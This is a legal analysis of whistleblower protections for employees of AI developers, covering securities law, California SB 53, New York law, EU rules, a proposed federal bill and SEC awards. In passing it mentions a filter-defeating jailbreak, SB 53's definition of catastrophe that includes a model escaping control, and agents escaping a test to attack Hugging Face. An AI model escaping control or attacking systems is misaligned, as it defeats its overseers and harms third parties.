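Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC before he was fired. He had also missed the 180-day deadline to file a retaliation complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

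The ruling disadvantages employees who report internally before going to the SEC. According to the National Law Review, about 85% of the people who had received SEC awards by then had first raised their concerns internally. An employee can avoid this disadvantage by writing to the SEC before she tells her manager, or on the same day. The Court noted that someone who reports to both is protected even if the employer knows only about the internal report and retaliates for that.

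### How Trevor Murray won and lost

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him $903,300 in 2017, but the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove that UBS meant to retaliate.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee must show only that her protected report was a "contributing factor" in the decision to punish her. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. JD Supra quotes the Court as saying this imbalance is "by design", because public health and safety may depend on whistleblowers coming forward.

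In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Judge Michael Park wrote that a report must "actually cause or help cause" the firing, according to Insurance Journal. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* records that the trial judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 and dismissed the case in March, after the two sides settled.

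The 2024 ruling in Murray's case still helps AI staff. Developers reorganize their teams often and can easily say that a critic's job disappeared in a reorganization, but the ruling requires the company to prove that the critic would have lost the job even without the report. Murray spent 14 years in litigation, though, and a less persistent engineer might settle much sooner for much less.

### Turning a safety concern into a securities report

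An employee who wants section 806 to cover a safety concern could reason as follows.

1. The company told investors X about its models, tests or safeguards.
2. An internal test result shows that X is false.
3. The difference is material.
4. The employee reasonably believes all this and reports it to someone on the statute's list.
5. Section 806 therefore protects her report.

A test result often can't show that a company misled investors, because the company has said nothing specific enough for the result to prove wrong. An employee who reports the result may still have a claim under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the company lied to its customers, since that section also covers wire fraud. Courts disagree about whether the wire fraud must also affect shareholders.

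She could also point to an SEC rule that requires listed companies to have procedures for bringing important information to the people who write their public filings. In 2023 the SEC charged Activision Blizzard, a video game company, partly because it had no adequate system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and assessing whether to disclose them. A developer whose safety testers never speak to its securities lawyers may have a similar weakness, which she could report without finding a false statement or half-truth.

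Attaullah Baig's case shows why she should name the rule. Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, and Meta fired him soon after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to securities regulators. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed his retaliation claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosure, or facts that would amount to securities or wire fraud. His concerns were about security at a product with an enormous number of users, but that did not make them reports under securities law. The judge allowed him to amend his complaint.

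The second premise depends on exactly what the company said and when. Suppose it announced that its filter blocked 99% of 10,000 harmful requests. One hundred requests got through, so a tester who finds another successful prompt has not contradicted the announcement. A trick that works on almost every request comes much closer to contradicting it. If the claim was true in March and the filter began failing in June, the company may not have misled anyone until it repeated the claim.

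Materiality is hard to judge, but the employee only needs to reasonably believe that the information is material. In *Potyondy v. Pacific Coast Energy*, an engineer had told executives that the company was falsifying its count of wells and misclassifying its oil reserves. The company called these routine technical disputes with no material effect on its accounts. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let the case go to trial anyway, according to the National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026). An engineer at Anthropic could probably argue that she reasonably believed a release-blocking test was material. At Amazon, she would need to explain why one model's filter matters to a company that size.

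The fourth premise requires a belief that is both sincere and reasonable. To judge reasonableness, courts generally compare her with someone of the same training and experience, so a senior tester may have to understand the test well, though not the finer points of securities law. If all her messages are about pandemics or human extinction, the company will argue that she never thought about investors and so didn't sincerely hold the belief. She may care far more about preventing a pandemic than about the share price, but she must also believe that the company is misleading shareholders or breaking an SEC rule.

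Even a reasonable belief does not protect an employee if her employer doesn't know what she is reporting. Karl Wirth, a senior vice president at Salesforce, complained in 2022 that the company was about to announce a "real-time" data product that would not work in real time for another nine months. Salesforce fired him two days after his last message. A federal judge rejected his retaliation claim (Berkman 2026, *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*). The judge accepted that Wirth could reasonably have believed the announcement would defraud shareholders, but found that his messages sounded like ordinary complaints about a product deadline and so did not alert Salesforce that he was blowing the whistle. He went to the SEC only after losing his job, which was too late for protection under Dodd-Frank.

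Potyondy had not used the word "fraud" either, and explained that he wanted to keep his job. The two rulings can be reconciled. Potyondy's judge was deciding whether he really believed there was fraud, and an allegation that someone intentionally falsified numbers is much closer to an accusation of fraud than a warning that a product isn't ready. An AI researcher who writes "I don't think we should ship this" takes the same risk Wirth did. She would be safer if she also said which statement to investors is false.

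The best precedent for protecting a report about safety is probably Gloss's case. He had told the company's outside auditors about possible fraud in its reports of dust emissions, which could lead to environmental fines. The Labor Department's board held that a report on an environmental subject could still be protected, as long as he reasonably believed that the company's handling of the fines broke one of the listed laws. The same should be true of a report about pathogens.

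### Five versions of the engineer's report

Suppose first that the company's quarterly report claims that its filter stops nearly all dangerous biology requests. The engineer finds a simple trick that defeats the filter nine times out of ten. She sends the result to the general counsel, quotes the claim and writes that it misleads shareholders. Section 806 very likely protects her, even if a bug in her scoring program turns out to have produced the result. If the counsel shows her the bug and she keeps repeating the accusation, her belief may stop being reasonable.

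Now suppose the company has told investors plainly that the filter often fails, and she tells the same lawyer that releasing the model would be reckless. She may be right, but investors already know what she knows, so there is no fraud to report. Broad warnings are less of an obstacle to her report. Ortutay reported that Anthropic warned about models outpacing its safety measures. An employee who knows that a particular measure has already failed could reasonably believe that this warning is misleading.

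A skipped test is often easier to prove than a dangerous capability. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for biological risks before release, and managers release one without the test. An engineer who reports this has to show only that the statement is false and that investors would care, not that the model is dangerous. Her case is weaker if the company only promised to test future models, because a broken promise is not fraud unless the company never meant to keep it. Repeating the promise after skipping the test, however, could be a misleading half-truth. Her case may also be weaker if the testing policy allows exceptions.

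In another version, nobody at the company has ever spoken publicly about biological risk or the filter. Silence alone usually isn't fraud, so she has little basis for reporting fraud. She might argue that the failure will probably delay an important release and that SEC rules require the company to describe such a trend in its next periodic report. That argument could support a reasonable belief of a violation if the delay would be expensive. If she is worried only about what the model might do to the public, these statutes probably do not protect her.

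Finally, suppose she reports the contradicted claim from the first version, but only to her manager, over lunch. A supervisor is a proper recipient under section 806, and the law does not require a written report. But she would have to prove what she said, and the manager may remember the conversation as being about the schedule. Dodd-Frank does not protect her, because she has not told the SEC. An email to her manager that evening, with a copy of the public statement, would give her evidence for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, and a written report to the SEC would add protection under Dodd-Frank.

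### Agreements that discourage people from contacting the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans impeding reports to the agency, including through employment contracts, severance agreements and internal policies. The SEC doesn't have to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality form, though it knew of no employee the form had kept from reporting.

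| Company | Year | What it did | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBR | 2015 | Threatened to discipline witnesses who discussed internal investigations without its lawyers' approval | $130,000 |
| Activision Blizzard | 2023 | Made departing staff tell it if the SEC contacted them | $35 million, which also covered its weak disclosure procedures |
| D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | 2023 | Banned staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC | $10 million |
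| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Had some clients sign settlements that let them answer the SEC but not contact it first | $18 million |
| Seven listed companies, including Equifax | 2024 | Made departing staff give up whistleblower awards | More than $3 million in total |

A general exception allowing complaints to government agencies may not protect a company from a violation. The law firm Davis Polk described cases in which agreements expressly allowed such complaints but made people waive any award. The SEC still treated the waiver as a violation, since someone who can't receive an award has less reason to report.

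An employee cannot sue under the rule. If the company fires her, she has to bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. If it only gives her an unlawful agreement, she can report it to the SEC.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the terms. By July, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers had asked the SEC's chair to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped workers from discussing the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

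According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers' lawyers argued that OpenAI's ban on disparagement had no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also invoked Sarbanes-Oxley and the law on trade secrets. If the lawyers described the agreements accurately, the complaint was strong, because less than a year earlier D. E. Shaw had paid $10 million over a similar omission, and OpenAI's status as a private company was no defense.

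Senator Charles Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI whether it had changed the agreements, how many employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He wanted answers by August 15, 2024. No reply appears to be public.

The SEC has apparently never announced a case against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have closed the matter quietly, decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or never finished. OpenAI changed its departure terms, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. The public criticism in May probably influenced these changes more than the SEC complaint did, since OpenAI had begun releasing people from the terms before the whistleblowers' letter.

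### Can a company silence staff by calling a result material nonpublic information?

A manager might tell the engineer that her test result is material nonpublic information and that she may not discuss it with anyone outside the company. This is sound advice if it warns her against trading on the result or discussing it with investors, but forbidding her to contact the SEC would violate Rule 21F-17. A convincing argument that the result is material would also help her show that investors should have been told about it.

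The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

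The immunity is broader than section 806 in one way, because the suspected violation need not involve investors. But an employee must suspect that somebody broke the law, and believing that a model is dangerous is not enough. The immunity also does not clearly defeat a claim for breach of contract, and it does not let her copy whatever she likes. Courts look at whether she took only what she reasonably needed, so a few test logs are much easier to defend than a copy of the model.

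Whether a report is protected can depend as much on who receives it as on what it says. The Commerce Department's AI testing center would be an obvious place to report a finding about pathogens, and because its staff are federal officials, the trade-secret immunity could apply. But section 806 requires a "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", and a court might decide that the center is neither because it mainly runs tests. State attorneys general are not on section 806's list of recipients.

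Section 806 protects reports to Congress, but only if they concern certain kinds of wrongdoing. Two Meta researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, allege that the company fired them in 2026 for giving Congress evidence about risks to children. Their lawyers' letter, which Grassley (2026) attached to his questions to Meta, alleges that each was the only member of his team to lose his job at the time. The lawyers say the two had reported anonymously, and suspect that Meta identified them from details in their statements and records of who had opened which files. Meta told DeFriez that a reorganization had eliminated his role. To use section 806, the researchers would have to show that they reasonably believed Meta was committing one of the frauds the section lists or breaking an SEC rule, not only that it was endangering children.

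Going to the press is much riskier. Two auditors at Boeing, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about weak controls over the company's computer systems, and Boeing fired them. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that section 806 does not protect leaks to the media. The auditors argued that a newspaper story might lead Congress or a regulator to act, but the judges would not add the media to the statute's list of recipients. *Dirks* may protect an employee who goes to the press from an insider trading charge, but not from being fired.

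A report to an outside evaluator may be protected, depending on the evaluator's role. The Labor Department's board accepted Gloss's report to an outside accounting firm as protected because auditors have authority to investigate misconduct. By the same reasoning, a report to a safety auditor whom the developer hired to look for violations might qualify, but a report to a research group studying the model independently probably would not. Reports to foreign governments are not protected against retaliation or trade-secret claims, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends a confidential result to the UK AI Security Institute could be fired and sued.

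### What listed developers' own policies add

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against employees who report suspected violations in good faith. Listed companies must also let staff send anonymous complaints about accounting and auditing to the board's audit committee. These systems were designed for problems such as bribery, harassment and false accounts. An employee can use them to report a failed safety test, but the person who receives her report may not know what the test measures.

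Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is better suited to safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of that policy, Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement agreement would stop staff from raising such concerns publicly. That promise lets an employee criticize the company, but it doesn't clearly let her reveal confidential test results as evidence.

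A company policy cannot take away rights under section 806, because the statute voids any agreement to waive them, but it can lead an employee to write a report that the statute doesn't cover. If the only question on a reporting form is which safety commitment the company broke, employees will write about safety commitments and may not mention investors. Wirth's case shows how a court may read such a complaint. A developer could fix this by adding a question about whether the result contradicts anything the company has told its shareholders.

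## Whistleblower protections that do not depend on harm to investors

A better reporting form can't help an engineer whose company has already told its shareholders that the pathogen filter often fails. She has no fraud to report, so securities law probably doesn't protect her. Some other laws would, because they protect an employee who reasonably believes that her employer is endangering the public, whatever it has told investors.

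Such a public-danger trigger would also help an engineer at Amazon, who would no longer have to explain why one model's filter matters to a company that size. It would help an engineer at a developer that has never mentioned biological risk, too. But not every failed securities claim would succeed under it. Karl Wirth's late data product at Salesforce endangered nobody, and Attaullah Baig would have had to argue that weak security at WhatsApp threatened public safety and not only privacy.

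### California's SB 53

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its employee protections cover only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (statute text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If an engineer who designs pathogen tests and a salesperson read the same internal page, only the engineer is covered. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition also leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility.

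The danger must also be large. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A test showing that a model gives untrained people modest help with poisons would probably not qualify, since each poisoning would kill only a few people.

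Under California's SB 53, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A safety failure that wiped $100 billion off Anthropic's market value but hurt nobody would therefore not be a catastrophe under that law, although it would be highly relevant under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin thinks it is unclear whether Congress is a "federal authority" and which attorney general the law means. It seems to mean California's, because the same statute requires the Attorney General to report to the state's legislature every year. "Federal authority" is broad enough to include the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which may not count as a regulator under section 806.

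SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the act itself, and this may prove more useful than the protection tied to the catastrophe threshold, which critics have concentrated on. Among other things, the act forbids "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a company announces that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and an engineer knows that a simple trick defeats it, she can report the announcement without mentioning shareholders. If managers skip a test promised in the framework, she can report that too, even if the company never told investors about the test.

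The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The ban is still stricter than Rule 10b-5 in one respect, because an honest but careless assurance can violate the ban, while carelessness is not enough for securities fraud.

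Employees outside the safety team can use California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a breach of federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it does not cover to report breaches of SB 53 in this way. The salesperson is therefore protected if she reports that the company lied about a model's danger, but not if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

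SB 53 uses the same burden of proof that helped Trevor Murray at the Supreme Court. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The act provides for lawyers' fees but doesn't mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects that omission to cause more litigation.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on her report. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. At a listed developer, these are the people who certify the quarterly accounts and sign the annual report, and they will find it hard to claim they didn't know about a safeguard failure after reading a report of it.

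### New York and the European Union

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will ban the same kinds of false statements, but it does not protect employees who report them. An earlier version did, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). None of the ten sections in the amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, deals with retaliation.

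This omission matters less because New York already has a general law protecting people who report dangers to the public. Section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers employees who report any practice they reasonably believe creates "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The practice need not be illegal, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it allows reports to a supervisor or to almost any public body in the country, including Congress and federal agencies. A court can award lost pay and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages.

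An employee who goes to a public body must normally try to warn her employer first and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy the evidence. A safety researcher in Google's Manhattan office may therefore have better protection for reporting a pure danger than a colleague in California.

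EU law protects people who report breaches of law, rather than danger in general. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a broken pathogen filter might itself be a breach. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have failed to act in time.

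The EU's AI Office has its own whistleblowing channel. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors advised on the channel, calls it the first in the world to specialize in AI. An engineer employed in Dublin by a developer could rely on the directive through Irish law, but a colleague in San Francisco who reported the same result probably could not.

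### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal statute gives private-sector AI workers the protection that section 740 gives workers in New York. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 and H.R.3460) would change that. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the Senate bill on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties.

The bill protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this clause the bill's main contribution because the employee need not point to any broken law. The bill also protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

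The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, but the bill doesn't mention reports to the press.

An employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into arbitration first.

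Under the bill, an employee may have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, although Gitau and colleagues count its six-year limit for suing among its strengths. She can sue only after filing that complaint and waiting 180 days without a final decision, and the bill takes its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. If the bill is read literally, she could lose her claim in half the time that section 806 allows, a problem Congress could fix with one sentence.

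| Report | SB 53 and California's general statute | New York's section 740 | S.1792, if enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tester tells her manager that the model gives expert help with a pathogen, as investors already know | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably thinks the response inadequate |
| A salesperson reports the same danger | No, unless she also reports a breach of law | Yes | Same as for the tester |
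| A tester reports modest help with poisons | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| A tester reports that managers broke the published safety framework | Yes | From 2027, or earlier if it creates a danger | Only if it creates a danger or breaks federal law |
| An employee tells a newspaper | No | No | No |

### Status and proposed changes

BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, listed no action on S.1792 after its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill does have bipartisan support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's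 chairman in support.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as the proposal's best chance of a vote. The defense bill was still before Congress in early December.

A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues praise them less. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state AI laws for three years, while Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development. SB 53 does not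 apply where federal law preempts it, so the draft might have suspended California's whistleblower protections while creating new federal ones.

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed many amendments to S.1792, including deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They think that with the phrase in place, an employee would have to prove both the danger and that the company responded inadequately, and almost any response would give the company a defense. They may overstate the problem, since the bill protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate. Still, a company could spend years arguing over what "appropriately" means.

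The amendments would also protect anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. As drafted, the bill would stop an evaluation firm from firing a tester for reporting a developer, but it wouldn't stop the developer from cutting off the firm's access. Other amendments would cover breaches of state AI laws, retaliation through an employee's visa, and, following SEC Rule 21F-17, agreements that discourage reporting. The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the fine for one violation next year could exceed $170 million.

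Another proposal concerns whether back pay includes shares, which the bill doesn't specify. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer at that pay who is out of work for two years, double back pay comes to about $1.1 million if the court counts only cash and $2.2 million if it also counts shares. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a judge might dismiss the value of shares as speculative, especially at a private company. Anthropic's listing should make that harder, because a judge can now look up the share price.

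### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI who rose to a leadership role there, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX listed. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports Kim's allegation that he pressed for safeguards on the Grok chatbot and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them although Musk expected proper safety testing. Kim also says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The suit is unlikely to have reached trial by December.

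Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He had few other options because SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, xAI was a private company that SpaceX had not yet bought, and Dodd-Frank would have required him to report to the SEC. California's general statute protects reports of illegality, which is probably why he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI can argue that Kim was predicting crimes rather than reporting them.

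A wrongful discharge claim may be more flexible, because it applies when a firing violates a fundamental public policy of the state. Luskin thinks this doctrine already gives AI employees in California significant rights without SB 53's "near impossible burdens". Kim's case could show whether she is right.

If xAI had fired him in early 2026 for the same complaints, he would have had a simpler argument under SB 53. Someone in charge of safeguards is probably a covered employee, his superiors were proper recipients of his complaints, and a chatbot that helps people build weapons of mass destruction is one of the law's catastrophic risks. His concern about discrimination would not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

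### Should a danger to the public be enough?

The main argument for a public-danger trigger is that legislatures are slower than AI developers, so a serious danger may not yet be illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter. Sayidali and colleagues add the example of an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents would escape during a test and attack Hugging Face. She might not have been able to name a law the test would break, and it is unclear whether any statute would have protected her for warning a government agency.

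Congress wrote the phrase "substantial and specific danger" into the law on federal employees decades ago. Companies can object that it is vague and that AI researchers often disagree about danger, but judges have partly defined it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court said in her case that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Chambers got her job back the next year.

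By that standard, a filter that fails nine times out of ten on a model due out next month is a specific danger. An employee who believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade fears a far greater harm, but she would probably lose her case if she couldn't connect that belief to something her company is doing.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because a report about a pathogen filter may contain the prompt that defeats it, and a report about a new training method may be worth billions to a competitor. California handles this fairly well by exempting employees' reports from public-records requests and telling the Attorney General to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. S.1792 has no such rule, although it protects only "lawful" acts and so would not excuse an employee who steals files. The federal immunity from trade-secret claims applies to reports of suspected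 violations of law, so under the bill an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law could keep her job and still be sued over the secrets in her report. Congress should extend the immunity to cover all the reports that S.1792 protects.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They exclude classified information, but a developer's instructions for defeating its filter are usually not classified. The case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, shows why the wording of such exclusions matters. In 2003 he told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions despite a warning of hijackings. The government fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor because the rule against such disclosures came from an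 agency and so did not count as a prohibition by law. If Congress wants to protect employees who announce that a safeguard has failed, but not the publication of the method for defeating it, it will have to write that distinction into the statute.

These proposals also overlap with existing law. An employee might already have claims under section 806, state statutes and the common law, so a company may face several claims over one firing. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that the existing protections are inadequate for AI insiders. The gaps between the laws are large, and S.1792 would close one that doesn't involve public danger. An OpenAI engineer who tells only her manager that the company is misleading investors about a model generally can't rely on section 806 or Dodd-Frank. The bill would protect her, because securities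 fraud committed in the course of developing AI violates federal law.

### None of these laws pays awards

An employee can recover compensation for retaliation under SB 53, California's general statute, New York's section 740 and the EU directive, but none of them pays her for information, and S.1792 wouldn't either. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually creates awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

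Even if California paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collected, as the SEC does, awards would be small unless the penalties grew. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000, well under a year's pay for the Anthropic engineer. For now, she has a chance at a large award only if she finds a securities violation.

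## How the SEC's whistleblower awards work

If the engineer finds a securities violation, the SEC will pay her only if her tip helps it win a case. Her award would be 10% to 30% of the money collected. It would come from a special fund financed by penalties from securities cases, so it wouldn't reduce what harmed investors get back.

### Four conditions for an award

A whistleblower's report must be voluntary, which mostly means that she makes it before anyone official asks. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, she is too late if the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general has already questioned her or her lawyer about the same subject as part of an investigation, even if she could have refused to answer. A letter to her employer doesn't disqualify her, because the question has to be directed to her. But if California's investigators have already interviewed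 an OpenAI employee about the attack on Hugging Face, that employee has probably lost the chance of an award on that subject.

The information must also be original, meaning that it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. A test result on an internal page qualifies, but a newspaper article about the result doesn't unless the whistleblower was the newspaper's source. An outsider can qualify through analysis alone, for example by showing a previously unnoticed contradiction between a developer's system cards and its prospectus, but a list of links to public documents isn't enough.

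The SEC must then win or settle a case based at least partly on the conduct she reported. Her information must have been specific, credible and timely enough to make the staff open an investigation or look into new conduct. If the staff were already investigating that conduct, her information must have contributed significantly to the result. She has little control over this, and the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It brought 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

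Finally, the sanctions, including penalties, repaid profits and interest, must exceed $1 million. The SEC applies this threshold to the amount the defendant has to pay, but bases the award on the amount it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped the staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC made no payment because it had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

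Money from most other lawsuits doesn't count toward an award. Once the SEC has won its own case, a whistleblower can also claim a share of certain related actions based on the same information, such as a federal prosecution. For state attorneys general, the U.S. Code mentions only criminal investigations, so a whistleblower would probably get nothing from civil penalties in California's suit against OpenAI. Shareholder suits don't count either, so a Google employee who had reported the Google+ bug could not have claimed any of the $350 million that Alphabet agreed to pay its shareholders. By contrast, the $100 million that Facebook paid the SEC over Cambridge Analytica could have supported awards of $10 million to $30 million.

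### From tip to payment

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tip | She files Form TCR and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of her knowledge | 30 days after she first gives the SEC the information |
| Investigation | Staff screen the tip and may open a case | None |
| Notice of covered action | The SEC lists the finished case on its website | Usually at the end of a month |
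| Claim | She files Form WB-APP | 90 days after the notice |
| Preliminary determination | Staff recommend a denial or a percentage | 60 days for her to object |
| Final order | The SEC grants or denies the award | None |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court reviews the order | 30 days after the order |

An employee can report anonymously and still qualify for an award, but only through a lawyer. She signs a tip form and gives it to the lawyer, who verifies her identity and files the tip without her name. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) also requires the lawyer to agree to hand over the signed form within seven days if the SEC suspects the employee of lying. She has to give her name when she claims the award.

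The SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential as far as it can, though a court may require it to produce documents that reveal them. An employer may also work out who the whistleblower is, for example if only five people opened the file with the test result.

After filing her tip, she may hear nothing for years, because the SEC generally doesn't comment on its investigations. It also doesn't have to tell her when the case ends. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), staff may contact her about the notice as a courtesy, but she is responsible for meeting the 90-day deadline. The SEC doesn't consider material she volunteers after submitting her claim, so the claim should include all her evidence.

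SEC staff may wait for every appeal in the underlying case to finish before evaluating a whistleblower's claim. If they recommend a denial and she doesn't respond, the denial becomes final and she loses her right to appeal. For routine denials, a faster procedure gives her 30 days to object. She can otherwise appeal a denial, but she can't appeal the size of an award between 10% and 30% if the SEC applied the proper factors.

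### What moves an award between 10% and 30%

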